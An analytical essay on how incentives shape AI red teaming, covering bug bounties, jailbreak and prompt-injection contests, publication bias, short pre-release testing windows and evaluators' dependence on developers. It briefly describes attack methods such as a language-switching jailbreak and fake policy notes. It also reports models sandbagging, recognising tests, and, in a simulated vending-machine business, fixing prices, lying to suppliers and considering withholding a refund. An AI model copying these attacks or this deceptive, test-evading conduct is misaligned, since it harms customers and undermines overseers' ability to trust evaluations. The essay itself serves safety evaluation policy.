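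GitHub separated its testers in July 2026 by splitting its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). OpenAI has kept its security programme open and applies a multiplier to the reward for good reports that include a reliable demonstration of the flaw. This benefits careful testers but does nothing to stop people from sending in junk with almost no effort.

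Invitation-only programmes avoid most of the flood of reports. Anthropic limited its May 2025 bounty to invited researchers so that it could respond promptly, and OpenAI's biology programme accepts people by application. Both select for experience in red teaming or a related field. In a programme with a wider scope, this would exclude many of the people most likely to notice bad medical advice or emotional dependence, such as nurses, teachers and worried relatives.

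*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that developers could afford to admit more people if language models graded the submissions. Anthropic's public challenge used an automated grader, which offers some evidence of how well this works. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, but about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again.

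That is a low error rate for a contest with fixed questions, and participants could usually resubmit. The grader's task was also easier than a bounty reviewer's, since it compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. An automated grader would be least reliable for reports of new kinds of failure, which a programme most needs to read, because they have no such reference answer.

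## Contests, publication and reputation

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, competed in more than 1,000 challenges to break AI models over almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He began because he found it funny to watch models fail, according to Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*.

Enjoyment also ranked high among the benefits that bounty hunters described to Akgul and colleagues, and one hunter compared the uncertainty to gambling. Contests and publications add recognition, which can lead to paid work. By June 2025, Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for leading AI labs, had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from its public contests (Gray Swan, 2025).

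Some findings earn recognition much more easily than others. Anyone can understand a screenshot of a famous chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. The pharmacist's twenty exchanges about a blood thinner take several minutes to read and some medical knowledge to judge, so fewer people will share them.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan opened the Arena, its public contest platform, in September 2024 and relaunched it in October 2026. The relaunch came with a $300,000 prompt-injection contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

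Gray Swan's earlier *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, shows how a leaderboard can direct this kind of search. The rules listed the behaviours that entrants had to cause, such as leaking a secured database or making an unauthorised transaction. Entrants could score one "break" for each behaviour they caused in each model, and ties went to the faster entrant. Half of the $171,800 in prize money went to the people with the most breaks, and the ten highest scorers could also get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

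Under these rules, entrants earned nothing for finding a second way to cause the same failure in the same model, but earned a full point for getting an old trick to work on another model. An entrant who found a good trick therefore did best to try it on every remaining model and behaviour before looking for a new one.

Entrants in a later Arena contest reused tricks widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. One group of nearly identical attacks, all from a single person, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This discovery was valuable because it revealed a weakness that many models share, but such reuse also means that the number of successful attacks greatly overstates the number of different flaws.

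The design also limited what entrants could discover. They knew which harmful action to cause, and the agent had only one turn to take it. They could find new ways to cause a failure the organisers had already thought of, but not a new kind of failure or one that develops over several turns.

Gray Swan's contest removed one common distortion by hiding the models' names and listing them in a different order for each person, so nobody could deliberately target the most famous one. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. No comparison group saw the names, so we don't know how uneven the attention would otherwise have been.

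Organisers can also pay for particular kinds of failure. The 2025 contest set aside $10,000, about 6% of the prize money, for cases in which a model refused a harmless request, and required each person's examples to differ meaningfully from one another. Most of the 2025 prize money rewarded the number of breaks, although Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises that Arena participants are "incentivized to find what's novel". That description better fits a small contest for the DEF CON hacking convention, where Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed the judges.

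### OpenAI's Kaggle challenge

OpenAI tried a more open design in August 2025 on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. It invited people to find previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The rules in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) suggested nine themes, including deception, sabotage and behaving differently during a test. Several of these themes concern harmful actions that no attacker prompted, which few bounty programmes cover.

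| | Arena agent contest, 2025 | OpenAI's Kaggle challenge, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize money | $171,800 in many small prizes | $500,000 in ten equal prizes |
| Task | Cause listed failures in unnamed models | Report up to five new flaws in one named model |
| Scoring | Mostly the number of breaks | Judges' ratings of harm, novelty and method |
| Methods | Prompts written by hand | Any method that leaves the weights unchanged |
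| Turnout | 1.8 million attempts | More than 600 submissions |

The figure for attempts comes from Gray Swan, which counted 62,000 successful attempts. Over 5,900 people took part in the Kaggle challenge, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research centre MCML about one of its members. The challenge had ten prizes and more than 600 submissions, so the average submission earned at most about $830, often for up to three weeks of work by a team. Many entrants probably cared at least as much about recognition as about the money.

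Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, along with the researcher Neel Nanda, rated each flaw from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Only two, severity and breadth, concerned harm, and the others were novelty, reproducibility and the insight behind the method. They also rated each report's clarity.

Suppose the judges simply added the five ratings, and consider two invented entries:

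| Criterion | Gradual flattery of patients | New trick that reveals hidden instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | 5 | 2 |
| Breadth | 5 | 2 |
| Novelty | 1 | 5 |
| Reproducibility | 2 | 10 |
| Insight | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 24 |

The flattery would harm more people, and more seriously, but the trick would easily win the contest. Rewarding the trick may be reasonable, since a clever method can help researchers find many other flaws. But an entrant who wanted a prize had good reason to choose the trick.

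### What won, and what critics said

One prize went to a team from University College London and Holistic AI, an AI governance company. The team built a tool for mapping an agent's actions and compared tests of the whole agent with tests of the model alone. In its press release, Holistic AI (2025) said the work exposed "never before discoverable" vulnerabilities and strengthened the company's leadership in its market.

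Fifteen teams that had won prizes or honourable mentions presented their work at a closing workshop. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner describes his favourite, which used invented notes about policy to fool the model into giving restricted information. The team measured the model's internal activity and showed that the model classified the notes as its own reasoning. Durner's own entry covered data leaks and a model hiding its abilities when it noticed a test. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, by Lin, Lu and colleagues, gives its findings memorable names, which probably helps other researchers remember and cite them.

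These findings are much more varied than a list of breaks, but none centres on bias or emotional dependence. The accounts come from entrants who chose to publicise their work, so they are weak evidence of how the ten prizes were spread across topics.

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the invitation to outsiders but criticised the emphasis on novelty. Weedon, who has led red teaming at a games company, pointed out that the challenge didn't emphasise familiar harms such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. She also found it unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about, whether it had addressed them, and how it would use the new findings.

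OpenAI could reasonably reply that another example of a familiar harm is less useful than work on fixing it. That reply is convincing only if somebody is doing that work, so Weedon's question about how OpenAI would use the findings matters. Her point about known flaws is also strong, because without a list of them, entrants had to guess what would count as new. A cautious entrant would have avoided any widely discussed subject, even if nobody had studied it in this model.

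### A rule change in the middle of a contest

A 2024 contest at DEF CON shows how quickly scoring rules can redirect a tester. Entrants looked for ways that OLMo, an open language model, behaved worse than its model card claimed. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a first bounty, earned with a jailbreak about bioterrorism that worked by switching between languages.

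On the second day, the organisers added a higher level for substantial flaws that entrants could demonstrate with hundreds of samples. The author gave up on jailbreaks and started asking the model about laws that didn't exist, which it summarised. The author submitted eight such prompts, then wrote twelve more after a reviewer explained that a larger bounty required twenty. The entry won the grand prize for best single submission and led to a warning in the model card about professional advice.

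This is only one person's account, but it is unusually direct evidence. The tester switched from a jailbreak to false output on the same model in the same week because the rules changed.

The organisers also began requiring submissions in English that day, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. That ruled out the kind of attack that had just worked. Organisers can avoid this problem by recruiting judges who can grade other languages. In late 2024, Singapore's government held a challenge on cultural bias in nine countries and languages, as Kennedy and colleagues describe.

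### What academic publication rewards

Academic researchers compete for publications and citations, and many of them look for new attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences and journals the ratio was 2.1 to 1. At three of the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

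The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Before he removed duplicates, the reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.4 to 1. Leaving out one review of a single type of attack, which cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, would have lowered the ratio to 1.1 to 1. Also leaving out a review of certified defences would have raised it to 1.5 to 1. The gap at security venues is larger and appears at all four major security conferences, so it is better evidence that those venues favour attacks.

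Zhang's explanation is that attacks are easier to turn into a paper. An attack only has to break one version of one model, but reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the model less useful. The same reasoning probably applies to flaws that take a long time to demonstrate, though Zhang didn't count them.

A high success rate makes an attack look more impressive, and researchers have a lot of freedom in how they calculate it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies often compare rates that measure different things. For example, one study might count a success if any of several attempts works, while another allows only one attempt. An attack that works 5% of the time would score 5% with one attempt, but about 92% with fifty independent attempts.

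The method of judging answers matters too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmful requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when the researchers checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when another model evaluated the answers. Neither study shows that researchers deliberately choose the more flattering method, but those who want to publish have a reason to.

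Published jailbreak success rates seem to hold up when someone repeats the original test. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and got success rates that differed from the originals by 5.7 percentage points on average. The comparison slightly favours the original papers, because the system tried again when its result was more than ten points below the published figure but not when it was too high. Each reconstruction took about 28 minutes, so time is now a poor excuse for not replicating results, though the lack of credit for doing so remains a problem.

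There is much less data on null results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that the scientific record as a whole favours positive results, but it doesn't measure how many failed red-teaming studies go unpublished. Counting them would be difficult because abandoned projects leave few traces.

There is also little direct evidence on whether publication discourages research on slow harms. Such an effect would make sense, because a study of emotional dependence has to follow users for months, whereas a researcher can test a new jailbreak on a standard list of prompts in a day. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes a related habit across red teaming, in which exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and reports rarely measure how much more someone could do with that content than with an ordinary web search.

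### The reputations of developers and evaluators

Developers risk the least embarrassment by publicising flaws they have already fixed. OpenAI's account of how GPT-4o sometimes imitated users' voices, for example, also described the mitigations. Such reports make a company look careful without making its current product look dangerous. But a responsible developer would also wait for a fix before publishing, to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders would need to know which flaws are never published to tell whether developers are being cautious or protecting their image.

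An evaluator benefits from striking results, especially if it also sells protection. Gray Swan offers software that monitors AI systems for attacks. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, which summarizes a talk by Gray Swan researcher Zou (2025), refers to "100% attack success rates" but also to one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Both figures can be correct if the first means that every agent failed at least once, but a company deciding whether to buy protection will probably remember the 100%.

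Evaluators also benefit from being seen as trustworthy, because developers decide who gets access. When announcing a $40 million funding round in *Latest News*, Gray Swan claimed that every major frontier lab trusts it. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* noted that 11 recent system cards name the company as a security evaluator. An evaluator that embarrassed its clients might lose that advantage, so the two incentives can conflict.

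The prompt-injection study by Dziemian and colleagues shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge the balance. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those tested, but nobody from Google. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. This doesn't mean the ranking is biased, since entrants couldn't see the models' names and a Meta model did relatively poorly. But the public can examine only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which worked on a Qwen model and failed on every closed model. The researchers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. Restricting access in this way limits misuse but prevents most outsiders from checking the results for the leading models.

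### What public attention can add

A developer may fix a flaw that it ignored in a private report once the flaw becomes public, because customers and journalists start asking about it. This is plausible, but there is little systematic evidence for it. The DEF CON entry did lead to a change in a model card, but the organisers had set up the contest to find gaps in that card, so it isn't an example of publicity overcoming a developer's reluctance. A better test would compare how quickly developers fix similar flaws after private and public reports. Outsiders can't make this comparison because developers publish too few of the private reports they receive.

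There is better evidence that contests find people whom employers would miss. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. A company recruiting security engineers would probably never have interviewed that lawyer.

Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to test frontier models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but he thinks the number would have fallen without a lot of work to keep them interested. The new Arena therefore offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan may invite the best performers to join paid tests.

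## Fixed testing windows

A testing window is the fixed period in which a red team has access to a model, usually before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026, while entrants in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest had weeks to attack their targets. A fixed window limits the search even for testers who don't care about money. In the expected-pay formula, it caps h, the hours a search can take. A three-day test will almost certainly miss a failure that takes two weeks to find, whatever the reward.

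### How long testers get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected public figures for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and advises readers who need verified figures to go to the original sources. Anthropic gives the same three working days in its system card for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
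| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
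| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Developers often don't disclose how long outside testers had with a model, so these models may not be typical. Testers may also spend only part of that time attacking the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red teaming.

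The testing times in miclchen's list don't decline steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from less than two weeks in September 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models has been short throughout, and was shortest for Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Those testers have an interest in asking for more time, but they may also be describing a change after the list ends.

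Two standards recommend much longer windows of at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), as quoted by miclchen, calls such a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe this as a requirement for developers that sign the Code. But the word "most" allows exceptions, and CSET points out that the Code is voluntary.

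The other standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to miclchen, it states that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises loopholes in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules, which are separate from its recommended testing time. The United States may have its own standard. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the government had not disclosed the document, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it set a minimum testing time.

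Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 had a testing window close to the recommended 20 business days. METR received its first checkpoint, a saved version of the model, on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release, and shared preliminary results 17 weekdays later. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the recommended time.

### Rare failures

A short window limits the number of trials, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a failure occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is

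1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the same calculation as for a crowd of bounty hunters looking for one flaw, with trials in place of people. The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every trial goes well.

| Trials | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

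Suppose an agent task takes half an hour and the developer lets a tester run 20 tasks at once, day and night. In three days, the tester could run 2,880 trials and would have a 25% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 trials. In four weeks, the tester could run 26,880 trials and would have a 93% chance of seeing it. A tester who wants something to report after three days therefore has a reason to look for common failures.

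Usage limits can matter as much as the number of days. According to Axios, evaluators often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. If five teams shared the 20 slots equally, each could run only 576 trials in three days, which gives a 6% chance of seeing the rare failure. Computing costs also limit testing. At a hypothetical $5 a trial, 30,000 trials would cost $150,000, so a team without that money would gain little from a longer window.

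When testers see no failures, they can still estimate how common the failure might be. They look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, but can't conclude that it is zero.

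Anthropic ran a test that suits this rule fairly well. It took a random sample of 9,000 requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, its coding agent, and reran them with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the checks flagged no sabotage, which implies a rate between zero and an upper limit of about one case in 3,000 requests. If the checks caught only half of all sabotage, the upper limit would double to about one in 1,500. Either limit applies only to requests like those in the sample.

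Most red teams don't choose conversations at random, so the formulas fit them less well. A good tester follows up on hints. Suppose a failure occurs only when people ask about stopping a medicine, which they do in 1% of conversations. If it occurs once in 10,000 conversations overall, it occurs once in 100 on that topic. A tester who guesses the topic, as a pharmacist might on the first day, needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, instead of 30,000.

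Adaptation can also make the formulas too optimistic. A thousand variations on one prompt are not a thousand independent trials, since they may all fail for the same reason. If an expert finds no failures after a week of clever attacks, the rule of three doesn't limit how often ordinary users will see one, because the expert's prompts aren't a sample of theirs. Charnock and colleagues add that sampling can't efficiently cover the huge range of possible inputs, so the results depend on the tester's techniques.

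Deeper access could reduce the number of trials testers need. Some developers can let testers see log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each piece of text. A tester could then estimate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear, but only for answers the tester has thought of.

More trials also won't help if a model behaves well because it recognises the test. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Opus 4.6, but warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. When shown a single conversation and asked about it, Opus 4.6 identified UK AISI's simulations as tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

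### Tests that take too long to build

Time spent building a test leaves less of the window for running it. A test that takes five days to build would leave 15 days for testing in a 20-day window, but it couldn't be finished in a three-day window. A test suite built for the previous model might be ready on the first day, so the team has a strong reason to reuse it and to look for the failures it was designed to detect.

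Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong, so they rely on public benchmarks and familiar prompting techniques, which mostly reveal obvious problems. This conclusion comes from published evaluations and discussions with experts. Nobody seems to have run a stronger test, which would give similar teams different amounts of time with the same model and compare what they find.

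The clearest case is Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

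Anthropic published a summary, co-written with Apollo, stating that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo could have run its existing tests and reported a clean result, which would have looked better for everyone involved. Its decision not to was more useful to readers, because a clean result from a model that recognises the tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

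How far the short window was to blame is harder to judge. Apollo had raised the problem of models recognising tests when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, according to Charnock and colleagues, so it had four months' warning. But a team can't know whether a new test will fool the next model until it has access to that model. The choice of test seems to matter too. In UK AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for Opus 4.5. Twenty business days might or might not have been enough for Apollo to build a better test.

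Anthropic had a similar problem with one of its own tests, which measured whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testing before release would miss it. Opus 4.6 did so badly that Anthropic concluded the test hadn't drawn out the model's real ability, and it had no replacement ready. This happened even though a developer has much freer access to its model than any outsider, so a longer window for outsiders wouldn't fully solve the problem. Someone also has to build new tests between releases.

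That work can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that buying one vulnerability could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the buyer would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with ten would cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it. The old benchmarks are becoming less useful because the best models all get high scores.

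According to UK AISI, France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends starting with the tests that are relevant to a decision when time, computing power or access is short. The advice is sensible, but it reinforces the developer's existing priorities. If a developer would delay a release because the model helps users make biological weapons, but not because it flatters them, the team will probably put off testing for flattery.

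### Failures that develop slowly

Some failures take a long time to appear even once. A conversation as long as the pharmacist's might take an hour. Suppose the drift happens in one in 50 such conversations. A tester working eight hours a day could hold 24 of these conversations in three days and would have a 38% chance of seeing the drift. In 20 days, the tester could hold 160 and would have a 96% chance.

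A second AI model could play the patient and hold thousands of conversations in a day. Testers can also write the first nineteen exchanges themselves and have the assistant produce only the twentieth. But these shortcuts may look artificial to the assistant. Anthropic used a similar one when training Opus 4.6 not to spiral into flattery, giving it a long, prewritten conversation that grew increasingly emotional. The model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

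Long agent tasks are sometimes easier to fit into a fixed testing window because time can be simulated. The testing company Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model agreed on prices with competitors, lied to suppliers about exclusive deals, and promised a customer a refund, then considered not sending it to save $3.50. A test of a single sale might have missed all of this. Andon Labs mainly wanted to measure how well the model could run a business, so it found this behavior partly by luck. It had also instructed the model that only its bank balance counted, and an agent with gentler instructions might behave better.

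Emotional dependence is much harder to study quickly than rare failures are, and researchers also need time to recruit participants and get their consent. Even 20 business days is too short for this work, so extending the window to meet the standards would help teams find rare failures much more than it would help them find dependence.

The same may be true of some agent failures. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects problems with memory, long tasks and large groups of agents to be harder to find in short tests. The post proposes a minimum testing period before a developer can use a model internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

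### Why developers keep windows short

The most obvious reason for fixed testing windows is the release schedule. Each week spent testing a finished model is a week without income from it, and a competitor may release something better in the meantime. The developer bears all of this cost but only part of the harm from a missed failure, so by Ross Anderson's argument it will probably choose a shorter window than users would want.

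Evaluators are in a weak position to object. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short windows and limited access to this dependence.

Developers also worry that an outsider might leak details of an unreleased model. That is a good reason to choose testers carefully and secure their access, but a weaker reason to limit their time, because an evaluator could already leak most of what matters after a week of deep access. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire automatically.

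Testing also takes up the developer's staff time, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and check what the evaluators want to publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't spend the first days negotiating.

Another argument for short windows is that models keep changing. If outsiders start 20 business days before the release, they may test something quite different from what the public gets. This is a problem for a final check of safeguards, but it may matter less for other kinds of test. For example, UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later found that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

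### Starting earlier and continuing after release

Developers could give testers more time without delaying the release by letting them start on earlier checkpoints. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. According to miclchen, OpenAI's red teamers worked on successive versions starting in early March 2024, before the launch on 13 May. They could build a test on one version and run it again on the next. If Apollo had been able to spend January developing experiments on rough versions of Opus 4.6, it could have used the last few days to run them.

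The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes a risk assessment that first covers the model's capabilities and then the measures that reduce its risks. Outsiders can contribute to both stages. Safeguards may not be ready until shortly before release, but capabilities can be tested much earlier, so there is little reason to leave all the outside work to the final week. Anthropic already uses earlier versions for some of its own work. Because checking for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning took so many resources, it ran that test on a snapshot from before the end of training.

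Early testing can also catch harm that happens before release. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, according to Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. To address this, annawang proposes requiring developers to register each checkpoint with an auditor and wait before using it for anything except safety testing. annawang also considers pausing further training during the wait, but rejects the idea partly because it would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

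Standing access would remove the deadline for some evaluators. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with reports at least every quarter. An evaluator who keeps access from one release to the next can spend a month on a test and still run it on the intended model.

Testing can also continue after release, which is the most realistic way to study emotional dependence. GPT-4o's red teamers kept working until late June, about six weeks after the launch. Real use provides far more conversations than any test, so even rare failures will occur, although the developer still needs a way to notice them. But users will already have been exposed to any failure that testers find. Outsiders who test only the public version face safeguards that can hide the model's capabilities, and rate limits that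 may leave them with too few trials.

Automation is most useful for finding rare failures. In the earlier example, a tester could run 20 agent tasks at a time. If the developer allowed 200, the tester could run 28,800 trials in three days, slightly more than they could previously run in four weeks. The release date could stay the same, but someone would have to pay for the extra computing power.

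## Employment, contracts and access

Lawrence Chan's remark that evaluators have to stay on companies' good side applies to other testers too. Staff depend on the developer for a salary, and contractors depend on it for the next job. This dependence can change what testers look for even when nobody forbids a question, because they can guess which findings would cause trouble. The change is hard to document because a tester who quietly avoids a subject leaves no record of it.

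### Staff and launch dates

Managers assign salaried red teamers their tasks and can halt an attack, as they did with the fake weather disaster. Launch dates also put pressure on red teamers, because a serious finding in the last week forces the company either to delay the launch or to release the model with a known problem, and colleagues will remember who found it.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. This is good evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone changed what they looked for. People in that position probably prefer familiar tests and problems that a colleague can fix quickly, though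 this is an inference.

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time and got violent and sexual images from it. Jones said that Microsoft acknowledged his reports but kept the product on the market, and that its lawyers told him to delete an open letter he had posted about the problem. He wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2024, and CNBC reported two days later that Microsoft had started to block some of the prompts. Jones probably found it easier to keep complaining because he didn't work on the product and had less to lose than a tester whose manager was responsible for the launch.

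### Contractors and repeat business

The expected-pay formula leaves out future work, which matters a lot to contractors. Suppose a contractor has an 80% chance of getting four more jobs at $3,000 each. If reporting a flaw that delays the launch would lower that chance to 60%, the report would cost the contractor an expected $2,400, which a fixed fee does not offset. The effect can also go the other way, because a client who wants serious findings will rehire the people who produce them. A contractor's guess about what the client wants therefore matters more than the contract's wording.

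Nondisclosure terms take away another reward, a public reputation, because contractors can show their findings only to the client. Clients have good reasons for these terms, since contractors may see an unreleased product or collect dangerous answers from the model. But if the client decides not to fix a flaw, the contractor can't warn users or tell another developer whose model might have the same problem.

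In November 2024, some artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, publicly complained that they were doing unpaid testing and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They opened the tool to the public without permission, and OpenAI suspended access within hours. The suspension was a response to the leak, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI punishes testers for unwelcome findings. The complaint does document a developer's control over what testers could show others. It's plausible that such control changes what contractors look for, but nobody seems to have tested this.

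### Evaluators who need another invitation

An external evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on that developer. METR lives mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free model access from those companies. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet for any organisation whose work requires access that only the developer can grant.

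The clearest documented effect of this dependence comes from METR, a nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledged that its choices were influenced by how much it needed good relationships with the companies. It let each company leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

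METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might have dropped those claims anyway. But METR attributed the omissions to its relationships with the companies, which suggests that equally weak claims might have been easier to keep if they had been flattering. The admission is mostly about how METR designed the pilot and reported the results, and gives less evidence about whether there was anything METR avoided looking for.

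Dependence hasn't prevented METR from publicly criticising a developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review, but the published version still included the disagreement.

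The terms can vary between two jobs for the same client. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it drafted the summary, Anthropic edited it, and METR approved the final version. METR had access to the model for ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Readers of the summary can't tell which of the words are Anthropic's.

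In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

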